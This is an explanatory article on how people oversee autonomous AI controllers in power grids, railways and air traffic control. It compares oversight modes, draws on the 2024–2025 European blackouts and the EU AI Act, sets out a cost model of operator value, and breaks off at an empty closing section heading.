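# Human oversight of autonomous AI in critical infrastructure: directing, approving and monitoring

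## What autonomous controllers do in infrastructure and why people oversee them

Human oversight of autonomous AI in critical infrastructure is the practice of keeping a trained person responsible for a power grid, railway, airspace or industrial plant while an AI system runs part of it. The AI system is an autonomous controller if it can choose and carry out control actions itself, even if it currently needs approval to act. The operator is the person responsible on shift. An oversight mode is a fixed division of work between the operator and the AI that sets who proposes, decides, acts and can intervene. The modes range from the AI only giving advice to the AI acting alone within limits that people set beforehand. In director-style control, the operator gives AI agents goals, priorities and limits during the shift, and the agents work out the details.

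Machines in critical infrastructure have long acted without human approval. A protective relay, for example, disconnects a power line when the current stays too high. But a relay has only one action and one trigger, while an autonomous controller chooses among many actions. Human operators make most of those choices today.

### Decisions in three control rooms

*Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes grid operators' work from inside RTE, the company that runs the French transmission grid. These engineers work in front of dozens of screens, steering the flow of power, making room for maintenance and trying to prevent blackouts. Forecasts in five-minute steps show them the next few hours. When they see a problem coming, they draw mostly on experience to find a remedy, then try it in a simulator before using it on the grid. Their software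 gives them a lot of data but very little advice. Learning to run an unfamiliar system can take an operator months.

The typical problem is an overloaded line. Current heats a power line, and the hot metal expands and sags. Each line therefore has a thermal limit and is overloaded when it carries more current than that limit allows. It can keep operating for a short time before automatic protection disconnects it. Until then, the operator can reroute power by switching other lines in or out, change the output of power stations, use batteries, or cut consumption by a few percent. Switching is quick, while starting a power station can take hours.

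In *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) define the last time to decide as the deadline minus the action's lead time. Suppose an alarm at 14:00 warns that protection equipment will disconnect a power line at 14:20. If rerouting the power takes five minutes, the operator must choose it by 14:15. If the operator would instead need to start a power station that takes two hours, the last time to decide was 12:20, before the alarm. Operators therefore take some actions in advance, based on a forecast, and accept that a few will prove unnecessary.

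When a delay or a broken signal disrupts a dense railway timetable, control centre staff respond by changing a train's speed, path or platform. They may have minutes to decide after an accident, or a few hours if there is a temporary obstruction. A local fix can cause delays across the network, since a train that waits for another also holds up the trains behind it. According to Mussi and colleagues, who include staff of the Swiss and German railways, one arrangement that railways are exploring would have an AI detect problems, choose new schedules and carry them out. Supervisors would review its performance and adjust settings such as which trains get priority.

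Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors. When traffic builds up, a supervisor splits a sector so that more people share the work, and when traffic thins out or staff run short, the supervisor merges sectors again. Supervisors can plan for a military exercise an hour or two ahead, but they have only minutes to respond if a colleague falls ill. At present they decide alone, using information scattered over several systems. The industry's proposed AI would predict when a change is needed and either recommend it or make it. A sector's capacity is partly limited by the workload of the people handling it, so a badly timed merge overloads them much as a badly chosen switching action overloads a power line.

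### Why one overloaded line matters

When a power line disconnects, its power shifts at once to the remaining lines. If one of those is already close to its limit, it may overload and disconnect too, leaving the others with even more power to carry. Grids follow a rule, called the (N-1) criterion, meant to stop this kind of cascading failure at the first step. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) defines it as requiring that the rest of the grid can handle the loss of an element without exceeding its operating limits. Operators test this by simulating each loss on a list in turn.

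The same regulation defines several states for a grid. In the normal state, the grid is within its limits and would stay within them after any loss on the list. In the alert state, it is still within its limits, but the available remedies could not contain at least one loss on the list. In the emergency state, it has already broken a limit. The definition of "normal" takes available remedies into account, so a grid may count as secure partly because a person or a machine could act in time. Its security then depends partly on who or what chooses the remedies.

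A blackout in the Balkans shows how the rule can fail. ENTSO-E's *Grid Incident in South-East Europe on 21 June 2024* (2025), the final investigation by the association of European transmission companies, describes a very hot day on which air conditioning made up about a third of consumption. Security checks beforehand had found nothing critical. At 12:09 a 400-kilovolt line in Montenegro short-circuited because it was too close to vegetation. Twelve minutes later a line between Albania and Greece did the same. Overcurrent protection then disconnected three more lines, and the voltage collapsed in Albania, Montenegro, Bosnia and Herzegovina and Croatia.

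One root cause, according to the investigators, was that after the first line was lost, no one detected the overloads that a second loss would cause. They recommend, among other things, checking how far each company's live monitoring extends into its neighbours' grids. Twelve minutes might have been enough for a quick remedy, if a suitable one existed, but the control room operators did not know they needed one. Other cascades leave less time. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, the one that blacked out Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 took about 90 seconds, which is too short to try out ideas in a simulator.

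### What the machine takes over

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four stages that designers can automate, each to a different degree: gathering information, interpreting it, deciding, and acting. For the overloaded line, gathering means reading the currents and switch positions, and interpreting means working out that losing one line would overload another. Deciding means picking a remedy, and acting means sending the command to the switches. Grid control rooms already automate much of the gathering, but people still do most of the deciding, the stage that an autonomous controller changes most.

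An older scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan has ten levels. At the lowest, the computer gives no help; at level five, it carries out its suggestion if the human approves; and at level ten, it acts and ignores the human. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) argued that this scale fits decision-making best and that information needs a separate scale. The distinction matters in practice because software that filters what appears on screen can shape a decision that formally belongs to the operator. An operator is unlikely to reduce the load on an overloaded power line that the display has left out.

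Once a machine handles several of these stages, the operator's job becomes supervisory control. The term comes from an analogy with managing staff, who turn a manager's general directives into detailed actions and report back in summary. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) gives a strict definition and a broad one. In the strict sense, the human sets starting conditions, makes occasional adjustments and receives information, while the computer senses the process and corrects it by itself. The broad sense also covers a computer that processes data for display or turns a short command into many detailed actions, even if it never checks the result. The two can look the same to the operator, who in both cases sees and acts only through the computer.

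A supervisor works in a cycle of five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene if necessary, and learn from the result. Sheridan, in *Automation*, counts diagnosing a problem as a separate step. An operator supervising a grid controller might plan to keep wind farms running for as long as possible, enter that as a priority, watch the controller reroute power around a hot line, stop it if it is about to cut off a hospital, and tighten its limits before the next shift. Someone who only watches a screen and holds a stop button does just two of the five steps, monitoring and intervening. Supervisors make small adjustments from moment to moment, but use what they learn to revise plans over much longer periods.

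All of the steps depend on situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening in the system, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In the Balkan case, control-room operators could know that a line had been lost, but they did not understand that the grid could no longer withstand another loss or foresee that it might collapse. Maintaining situation awareness is harder for a supervisor than for someone who works the controls, and the usual explanation for this is more than forty years old.

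### Why people stay, and the trouble with keeping them

The usual reason for keeping a human operator is that machines fail. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) argued that no one can build a complex system that never fails, and that automation is especially poor at detecting its own failures and responding to them. It concluded that people should monitor and supervise automation and intervene when necessary. It also argued that people are more flexible when something happens that no designer foresaw.

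Marot and colleagues rest their case more on responsibility. They argue that someone has to coordinate with other companies, explain decisions and answer for them, and that only humans can reasonably do that today. Better machines can shrink the advantage that human flexibility gives over particular machines, but they matter less to this argument because answering for a blackout has less to do with skill. However, an operator who is there only to be answerable may not make the grid any safer.

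In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge disputed the assumption that a person left in charge of an automated process will be able to rescue it when it fails. Her examples come mainly from process plants and aircraft, but the paper opens with electric power networks, and her argument applies almost unchanged to the overloaded line.

The designer regards the operator as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. This leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. The collection tends to include the hard tasks, while the machine does the easy, frequent work. Broadly, the operator's job is now to watch the automation and take over when it goes wrong.

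Monitoring a controller is hard. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Alarms can alert the operator to problems, but someone then has to notice when the alarms fail. A more fundamental problem arises if the computer got the job because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can. The person then cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. A grid operator, for example, might be asked to vet a switching plan that the controller picked from thousands of candidates, most of which the operator will never see.

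Taking over from an automated controller is harder than monitoring it, because it requires abilities that monitoring does not exercise. Physical skills deteriorate without use. Knowledge of how the process behaves also becomes harder to recall, and people build it only by acting on the process and seeing the results. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but an operator responding to an alarm does not have that time. The alarm usually means that something unusual is wrong, which requires an operator who is more skilled and less busy than average, and the operator is unlikely to be either at that moment.

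The first operators of an automated plant can draw on their experience of running it by hand, but their successors lack that experience. Operators also get less practice the better the automation works, so the most successful systems may need the most spending on training.

Bainbridge's paper is short, and it argues from other people's studies rather than measuring how often rescues fail. Some of the studies it cites suggest that automation can help operators. In one cockpit simulator experiment, control was better with an autopilot than without it. In another, pilots planned more during aircraft emergencies when the autopilot was flying, apparently because it gave them time to think. Bainbridge also makes exceptions for a process that is cheap and simple to shut down, which should shut itself down, and for one that can fail within seconds, which needs a reliable automatic response. A national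 grid fits the first exception badly, since shutting it down is the disaster that everyone is trying to avoid. The Iberian cascade comes close to the second. The argument is strongest when a person has some minutes to act and is expected to use them, which is often the case with an overloaded line.

Marot and colleagues expect the same trouble in grid control rooms. Grid operators know their part of the network deeply, and Marot and colleagues fear that persuasive recommendations would erode that knowledge, leaving operators without it when the system fails. Three problems follow, and they recur wherever people supervise machines. Operators can trust the controller too much and miss its errors, or too little and interfere needlessly. Automation surprise occurs when the controller does something the operator did not expect, or fails to do something they did. Skill fade is the loss of an ability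 through lack of use.

### Two meanings of "human in the loop"

The phrase "human in the loop", common in discussions of oversight, has a broad and a narrow meaning. In the broad sense, it covers any arrangement in which a person takes part. The National Research Council used it this way when it recommended testing air traffic tools in human-in-the-loop simulation, meaning simulation with real people. Mussi and colleagues also use it broadly, for designs that keep final decisions under human supervision. In the narrow sense, the AI proposes an action and cannot proceed until a person consents. Mussi and colleagues call this "management by consent" in air traffic control, and a plainer name is approval mode.

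The difference is easy to miss in a specification or a sales document. A grid controller that reroutes power by itself while an operator watches has a human in the loop only in the broad sense, because the switches may already have moved by the time the operator objects.

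## Choosing an oversight mode by time, consequence and law

Six oversight modes cover most of the arrangements that infrastructure companies use or are considering.

| Mode | Who proposes | Who decides | Who acts | How a person can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | AI | Operator | Operator | By ignoring the advice |
| Approval | AI | Operator, for each action | AI, after consent | By refusing consent |
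| Monitoring | AI | AI | AI | By interrupting or overriding |
| Director-style control | Operator gives goals, AI agents work out details | Operator on goals and limits during the shift, AI agents on actions | AI agents | By changing the directions or interrupting |
| Command | AI | AI, within limits that people set in advance | AI | When the AI escalates a case, or by revising the limits |
| No human | AI | AI | AI | Only afterwards, by changing the system |

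When a power line is heating up, an AI in advice mode lists several ways to reroute the power, and the operator picks one and sends the commands. In approval mode, the AI prepares the commands and waits for the operator to approve them. In monitoring mode, it sends them while the operator watches. In director-style control, the operator might tell the AI agents at noon to keep that line below 90% of its limit without cutting wind power, then adjust the priorities when the weather changes. In command mode, engineers set such limits weeks in advance, along with a rule on which cases the AI must pass to a person. Protective relays already operate without human involvement.

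One controller can run in different oversight modes for different actions. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which covers telecom networks, treats a system's authority to act as separate from its other abilities. The system's outputs can remain advisory, need human approval, or take effect automatically within an authorised scope. The paper argues that the degree of automation does not reliably show whether a company should trust a system to change the network. By the same logic, a grid company might let a controller adjust transformers by itself but require human approval before it opens a major line.

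### Where director-style control fits

Researchers and regulators divide up the modes differently, and the labels can be misleading. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes three forms of interaction for AI4REALNET, a European research project on power grids, railways and air traffic. One of these, "AI-assisted full human control", is advice mode. The AI may gather and combine information and even select options, but the operator carries out every action.

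In "joint human-AI decision-making", the operator and the AI can each observe, decide and act independently, so each needs to know what the other is doing. If both reroute power around the same overloaded line, their combined actions might overload another. None of the six modes quite covers this arrangement, because both parties can control the same system. Leyli-abadi and colleagues also describe a more cautious version, in which the AI makes specific proposals that the operator can accept, reject or modify.

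"Full AI-based control" is close to director-style control because a person still directs the work. The operator combines simple autonomous functions, each easy to understand from the outside, to accomplish a task. Ideally, the operator never has to intervene inside them. If something fails, the system must be able to fall back to lower levels of automation, where a person can control the details.

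*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) distinguishes four modes by the person's role. The person has no routine role in fully automated operation, and is a passive supervisor in monitoring mode, a gatekeeper in approval mode and a policy-maker in command mode. The scheme covers systems that act, so it has no separate advice mode. It also has no obvious place for an operator who steers the AI throughout a shift.

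Director-style control falls between monitoring and command in the timing of human input. In monitoring mode, the operator responds to actions the AI has already chosen. In command mode, people do most of their work before the shift begins. A director gives instructions while the system is running but before the AI chooses individual actions. The director does not need time to judge every action, yet can still respond to events that nobody foresaw before the shift.

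Mussi and colleagues favour the director role because passive supervisors quickly lose vigilance and gradually lose skills. They argue that giving directions keeps the operator engaged and supports situation awareness. They infer this from research on other kinds of supervision and did not compare directors with monitors in an experiment.

In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses another scale, which sorts AI systems into three levels. Level 1 systems assist a human by presenting information or supporting a decision. At level 2, humans and AI work as a team. The AI either cooperates on the human's goal under a fixed division of work, or collaborates on a shared goal and can renegotiate who does what. At level 3, the AI decides and acts, with a human as a safeguard or with no supervision. Advice mode belongs in level 1, and operation with no human belongs at the top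 of level 3. Approval and director-style control fit best in level 2, although EASA's categories do not exactly match the six modes. The agency's 2024 guidance gives detailed objectives only for levels 1 and 2.

### Working out whether there is time to ask

The last time to decide, which is the deadline minus the action's lead time, turns part of the choice into arithmetic. Suppose protection equipment will disconnect an overloaded line in 10 minutes. Detecting the problem takes 1 minute and human judgement takes 4, so the operator can consent at minute 5. If the remedy takes 3 minutes, the last time to decide is minute 7, and approval mode fits with 2 minutes to spare. If the remedy takes 7 minutes, the last time to decide is minute 3, and consent comes 2 minutes too late. Approval mode therefore works only if:

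detection time + judgement time + lead time ≤ time until the deadline

When approval fails this test, a person may still have a useful role. In the seven-minute case, a controller in monitoring mode could start the remedy at minute 1 and finish it at minute 8. An operator who starts judging the remedy at minute 1 decides at minute 5, while it is still under way. If the operator can halt it safely, the remaining 5 minutes are enough for a different remedy that takes 3. The operator's right to intervene is worth little if nobody can halt the first remedy.

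A company can also change how much time is available for approval and how much approval takes. Forecasting the overload an hour ahead gives people time to approve almost any remedy. A remedy that takes effect faster also leaves more time to decide. Operators can study standard remedies before a shift, so that during an incident they only need to check whether one applies. Telling people to decide faster also saves minutes, but it cuts the checking that justified asking them.

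Using average times makes the test look easier to pass than it is. If judgement usually takes 4 minutes but sometimes takes 7, the 3-minute remedy will sometimes come too late. Disturbances also tend to cause several problems at once, so the operator may be busy with another alarm when a consent request arrives from the AI. Planners should therefore use a slow but realistic judgement time, measured under load.

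They also have to decide what happens if the operator does not answer. Some systems give the operator a minute to object, then act if there is no objection. Sheridan's ten-level scale has a separate level for this arrangement, just above approval. Here it counts as monitoring mode, because silence lets the action proceed. An inattentive operator will block good actions in approval mode and let bad ones through with a veto, and which is worse depends on the action.

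### The Iberian blackout

In the blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal, people had hours to make some decisions but less than a minute to respond to some events. It was the first blackout on the European grid caused by excessive voltage. Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power, such as a shunt reactor, lowers the voltage nearby. Shunt reactors are large coils, which Spanish operators connected and disconnected by hand.

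Some of the relevant choices came well before the blackout. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) reports that a generating unit in Andalusia became unavailable the evening before and that another unit replaced it overnight. In the morning, the Spanish grid company concluded from security assessments that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. The first significant voltage variations appeared at 10:30, two hours before the collapse.

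Power oscillated between parts of the grid from 12:03 to 12:08 p.m. and again from 12:19 to 12:22. Spanish and French operators followed a common protocol, switching lines on, reducing exports from Spain to France and setting the direct-current link between the countries to carry fixed power. The oscillations died down, but the same measures raised the voltage. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors while the oscillations were pulling the voltage down.

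By 12:32 the voltage had settled below 420 kilovolts, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the final investigation. It then began to rise. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. Another 727 megawatts disconnected at 12:33:16, and 928 more over the next two seconds. These generators had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss pushed the voltage higher and caused further disconnections. At 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. Five seconds later, the last link to France disconnected.

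Approval mode could not have worked during that final rise. An operator who took 1 minute to detect the problem and 4 to judge it, as in the earlier example, would have been ready to consent at 12:37, more than three minutes after the grid went down. Even an operator who needed only 30 seconds for both steps would have had 27 seconds left to switch equipment before the Granada transformer disconnected. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a presentation of the final report, reports that about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in service at 12:32. Manual switching was too slow for operators to connect the rest in time.

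Closer monitoring might not have helped. When the Granada transformer disconnected, the voltage on its high-voltage side was 417.9 kilovolts, well below Spain's upper limit of 435. Some generators had protection settings that disconnected them earlier than the rules allowed. According to pv magazine, operators also could not see in real time the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying.

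An operator who needed 5 minutes to notice and judge a shortage of reactive power would have had another 5 to carry out a remedy in the ten minutes between the end of the oscillations and the final rise. The investigators found in simulations that larger reactive power margins could have prevented the cascade. A tool that showed how thin the margin was and proposed reconnecting reactors might therefore have helped, even in advice mode. Whether it would have been enough depends on how long the switching took and how much capacity was available.

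Both countries' automatic defence plans also failed to stop the cascade. They disconnected customers as designed, but engineers had built them mainly for a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency, and high voltage drove this cascade. The investigators now recommend automatic control of shunt reactors and defence plans that respond to fast voltage changes. A simple rule that connects a reactor above a certain voltage might provide part of this control without AI. Grid companies can then have people make the slower decisions about how much margin to hold.

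### Actions that nobody can take back

A blackout in the Czech Republic shows why the time before an action is only half of the test for choosing an oversight mode. ENTSO-E's *Grid Incident in Czech Republic on 4 July 2025* (2025) describes an overloaded line much like the one in the examples above. At 11:51:08 a conductor broke on a 400-kilovolt line and the line disconnected. Calculations just beforehand had predicted that a smaller line, V208, would carry 98.2% of its limit if the larger one disconnected. But a boiler fault cut the output of a nearby power station, and other generation in the area also fell. By 11:52 the load on V208 was 126% of its limit, and it later reached 143%.

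The operator switched V208 off at 11:59:44, more than eight minutes after the first loss. Its power shifted to the area's remaining connections, including one in a substation that was already at 115.5% of its limit. Three seconds later a relay opened that connection. The last link disconnected within a tenth of a second, cutting the area off from the rest of the grid and leaving it about 1,800 megawatts short. The area collapsed in less than a second, and the country's grid lost 28% of its consumption.

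ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), a summary of the final report, attributes the growing overloads to the unexpected fall in generation and confirms that disconnecting the overloaded line triggered the separation. The time test would have allowed approval, since several minutes passed between the first overload and the switching. But if a controller in monitoring mode had taken the same action, the operator would have had three seconds to notice the mistake and reverse it, and a stop button would not have helped.

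A company choosing a mode therefore needs to know how long a person has to judge an action before it starts and how long they have to undo it afterwards. Different combinations of these two times suggest different modes.

| | A person can undo the action in time | A person cannot undo it in time |
|---|---|---|
| Time to judge it beforehand | Monitoring or director-style control may be enough | Approval |
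| No time to judge it beforehand | Monitoring, with narrow limits | Command or no human, with tested limits and an independent safeguard |

Human approval does not guarantee a good decision. A person chose to switch off V208, and another person might have approved the same action if an AI had proposed it. The table shows only where an operator's judgement could affect the outcome, so whether it improves the outcome must be estimated separately.

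Independent protection can make an error less serious. Railway signalling works separately from the system that reschedules trains, so Mussi and colleagues expect that rescheduling decisions cannot create safety-critical situations. A bad decision might strand thousands of passengers, but the signals should still keep trains apart. A railway can therefore give a rescheduling AI more freedom than a grid company can give an AI that opens major lines, because opening a line can itself start a cascade of failures.

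Sharma and Pursiainen recommend monitoring for predictive maintenance and steady operation, and approval for restoring service or reconfiguring the system, because errors there can do major harm. They accept full automation for balancing power within milliseconds or stopping a cascade, if safeguards make it safe. Their approach handles the Iberian problem, where a very important decision had to be made faster than a person could make it. A rule requiring approval for every high-consequence action would have failed there.

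Their case for command mode is weaker. They recommend it for crises and unexpected events, because these involve political, legal and ethical trade-offs for which people must answer. Yet they also argue that real crises go beyond what anyone modelled in advance, so limits written beforehand may not fit. Command mode then helps only if people can rewrite the goals and limits during the crisis, which is much the same job as a director's.

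### Controllers that already act by themselves

The best-known autonomous controllers run slow industrial processes within narrow limits. Google began in 2016 with an AI that recommended settings for cooling its data centres. Operators found that applying the recommendations took too much effort, and by 2018 the company had let the AI control the cooling directly. Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and chose among those that met its safety limits. The local control system checked the choice against its own limits before applying it. Operators could switch from AI control back to ordinary rules at any time.

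Google reported average energy savings of around 30%, up from 12% when direct control began. This arrangement combines command and monitoring because engineers set the limits beforehand and operators can interrupt during use. It suits cooling well because temperatures take time to change, the ordinary controls can take over, and an error affects one site instead of an entire country. The savings show that the controller was useful but don't measure how many errors operators caught.

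In early 2022, the automation company Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let an AI run a distillation column in Japan for 35 days. The column separates a liquid mixture by heating it, and staff had previously adjusted its valves by hand because conventional automatic control could not manage it well. The AI kept the products within specification as the weather changed. ENEOS Materials, which took over the plant, formally adopted the system in 2023. Yokogawa reported that the system cut steam use and carbon dioxide emissions by about 40% compared with manual control.

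The refiner ENEOS and the AI company Preferred Networks put an AI in continuous control of a unit at a petrochemical plant in Kawasaki in 2023. The unit extracts butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. They later extended the approach to equipment that processes crude oil. Like Google's system, these controllers adjust a defined set of valves or settings within a single site. Their results are encouraging for similar processes but provide little evidence about AI control of a national grid, where one switching action can affect several countries.

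Grid companies have been more cautious. GridOptions, one of the first AI-based decision tools in a transmission company's control room, recommends ways to prevent overloads over the next 24 hours. It gives operators several plans, with the advantages and disadvantages of each, and leaves every action to them, so it works in advice mode. Leyli-abadi and colleagues, some of whom work for grid companies, want evidence that the tool is reliable, robust and explainable before anyone tries a more autonomous mode. They also want operators to have time to learn how it behaves and to build trust in it.

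Telecom operators keep a similar separation when they use large language models. Zhang and colleagues describe how the models can interpret requests, assemble evidence and draft configuration changes. Other systems then check, authorise and carry out the changes, with procedures for undoing them. A person may or may not approve each change, but the language model does not control the network directly, so a faulty proposal still has to pass checks that do not depend on the model.

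### What law and standards require

European law will require human oversight of some infrastructure AI, but it does not prescribe a single mode. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, spot anomalies and interpret its output. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. They must be able to ignore or override the output and to stop the system in a safe state.

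The Act does not prohibit fully automated operation, as Sharma and Pursiainen note, so a person need not approve every action. Director-style control could comply if the operator can understand, override and stop the agents, while advice mode could fail to comply if the operator cannot tell when the advice is wrong.

To meet the requirement for a safe stop, the designer has to specify what takes over when the AI stops, such as fixed rules or an operator who has enough time and information. A grid controller that simply stops while it is reducing an overload could leave the grid worse off than before. The company using the system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A junior operator who needs a manager's permission to override the AI might not meet that condition in an emergency.

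Article 14 does not yet apply to these systems. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI embedded in products that EU safety legislation already covers, the date is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The delay was partly meant to give companies access to the technical standards before they had to comply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

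Some autonomous controllers may fall outside these rules even then. For electricity, gas, heating, water, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure, the high-risk category covers AI used as a safety component. An explanatory passage in the 2024 Act describes such components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. An AI that shuts down a dangerous pump fits that description, but one that routes power all day may not. The EU regulates much railway and aviation equipment through separate safety laws, and Article 14 does not apply directly to products under those laws.

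The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200, published in 2024, covers the controllability of automated AI systems in more detail. Sharma and Pursiainen highlight its attention to observability, transfer of control, reactions to uncertainty, and verification that control works. For a grid controller, this means operators can see what it is doing and take over in time, it responds safely to uncertainty, and tests confirm all of this. A related report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, covers non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment, such as a relay that disconnects a line whatever the controller does. Both documents are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

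Industry rules often regulate the people or the state of the system instead of the AI. For example, the (N-1) criterion in the European grid regulation applies whether a person or an AI chooses the remedies. North American reliability standards require grid companies to staff their real-time control positions with certified operators. A company could meet that requirement under any of several oversight modes, so the requirement does not determine how much authority the AI has.

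Nuclear rules come closer to requiring approval. The rules under which US regulators licensed today's reactors let only licensed operators manipulate the reactor controls. Anyone who operates other equipment that could affect the reactor's power needs the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls. These rules leave little room for an AI to change a reactor's output to suit the grid without an operator's approval.

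In December 2025, the US security agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and partners in other countries published a broader set of joint principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The principles call for human oversight and failsafe mechanisms, and they advise against letting large language models make safety decisions. They are not legally binding, and a company that follows them still has to work out, for each action, whether its operators have time to reject it.

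## Estimating what the operator adds and costs

An operator improves on an autonomous controller by stopping its errors, and makes things worse by blocking actions that were right. The operator's time also costs money. A simple model puts these effects on one scale, for a single decision by the controller:

net benefit = (error rate × catch rate × cost of an error) − (rate of correct actions × false-override rate × cost of a false override) − cost of the operator's time

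The catch rate is the share of the controller's errors that the operator notices and corrects in time. The false-override rate is the share of the controller's correct actions that the operator overrides. The model compares the controller and operator working together to the controller working alone. Costs can be in euros or lost megawatt-hours, as long as every term uses the same unit.

### A worked example

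These figures are invented. Suppose a controller gets 2% of its decisions wrong, each error costs 100, and the operator catches 60% of the errors. The operator also overrides 1% of the correct actions, at a cost of 20 each time. Over 1,000 decisions, the controller makes 20 errors and the operator catches 12, which saves 1,200. The operator also overrides about 10 of the 980 correct actions, which costs 196. The operator therefore adds a net value of about 1.0 per decision, before time costs.

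Now suppose the company buys a better controller, which gets only 0.1% of its decisions wrong. People tend to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, so assume the catch rate drops to 30%. In 1,000 decisions there is one error, and a 30% chance of catching it is worth 30. The operator still spoils about 10 correct actions, which loses 200. The operator's net contribution therefore falls from 1.0 per decision to about −0.17, even before counting the operator's time.

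The operator's net value becomes positive again if errors are expensive enough. With the better controller, the operator breaks even when an error costs about 670, or about 2,300 if the operator's time costs 0.5 per decision. A company might therefore drop the operator from a controller that reduces cooling bills but keep one for a controller that switches major lines, even if the controllers are equally reliable.

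Leaving time aside, the model reduces to one comparison. The operator helps if:

errors per correct action > (false-override rate ÷ catch rate) × (cost of a false override ÷ cost of an error)

For the better controller, the right-hand side is (0.01 ÷ 0.3) × (20 ÷ 100), or about one error for every 150 correct actions, while the controller makes one for every 999. Halving the false-override rate lowers this threshold as much as doubling the catch rate does, and it may be easier. An operator with a few minutes could try an override in the simulator before using it on the grid.

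### What the model leaves out

A single figure for the cost of an error can mislead when a few errors cost far more than the rest. Suppose that one in a hundred of the better controller's errors causes a blackout costing 100,000, and that the rest still cost 100. The average error then costs about 1,100, well above the break-even point. But if the operator catches 30% of the ordinary errors and none that lead to blackouts, the operator still causes a net loss of 0.17 per decision. A company therefore needs a separate catch rate for the worst errors, which are also the ones it has seen least often.

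A company also can't set the catch rate and the false-override rate independently. If managers tell an operator to be more suspicious, the operator will probably catch more errors but also block more correct actions.

The estimate also omits delay. In approval mode, correct actions wait for consent along with the wrong ones. If each wait reduces the value of a decision by only 0.1, because a line stays hot for longer, delay alone lowers the operator's contribution by about 100 over 1,000 decisions. If consent always comes after the deadline for deciding, the operator has in effect overridden every action, good or bad.

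Operators do more than check individual decisions. They stand by in case the controller stops altogether. They also give it goals, and better goals lower its error rate. For the less reliable controller, cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% would save 1.0 per decision, about as much as all the checking in the example saves.

### Experiments with people, AI and both together

To find out whether an operator usually improves or worsens an AI's results, researchers have to measure the AI both with and without the operator. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments gave 370 comparisons on tasks such as classifying images and spotting fake reviews.

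The researchers reported the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. People working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people working alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

The right comparison depends on the decision a company faces. The 0.64 figure is encouraging for a company considering whether an AI tool would improve its operators' performance. It doesn't help a company that already has a capable controller and wants to know whether adding an operator would improve on it.

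The average also combines two opposite results. The combination beat both people and the AI by 0.46 where people were better to begin with, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. Both patterns appeared in one of the experiments, which used the same screen layout and an AI that was right 73% of the time on both tasks. When judging fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. When classifying pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

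To raise accuracy from 73% to 90%, people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every 100 pictures, which in the model is a catch rate of at least 63%. With the hotel reviews, people changed more right answers to wrong than wrong answers to right, a net loss of 4 in every 100. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. Both results fit this hypothesis.

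False overrides can be far more common than the 1% in the worked example. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports a lie-detection experiment in which the AI alone was right 90% of the time, while people who saw its judgements were right 76% of the time. They must have overturned about one in six of its correct judgements, or more if they corrected any of its errors. Giving people information about the AI's accuracy and confidence did not make them more accurate than the AI alone.

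Grid operators would probably override less often than that. More than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied used advice mode, in which the AI gives its input and a person then makes the final decision. Participants had to give an answer every time. In monitoring mode, the action stands if the operator does nothing, so overriding takes more effort than agreeing. That extra effort may also lower the catch rate.

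### What newer studies change

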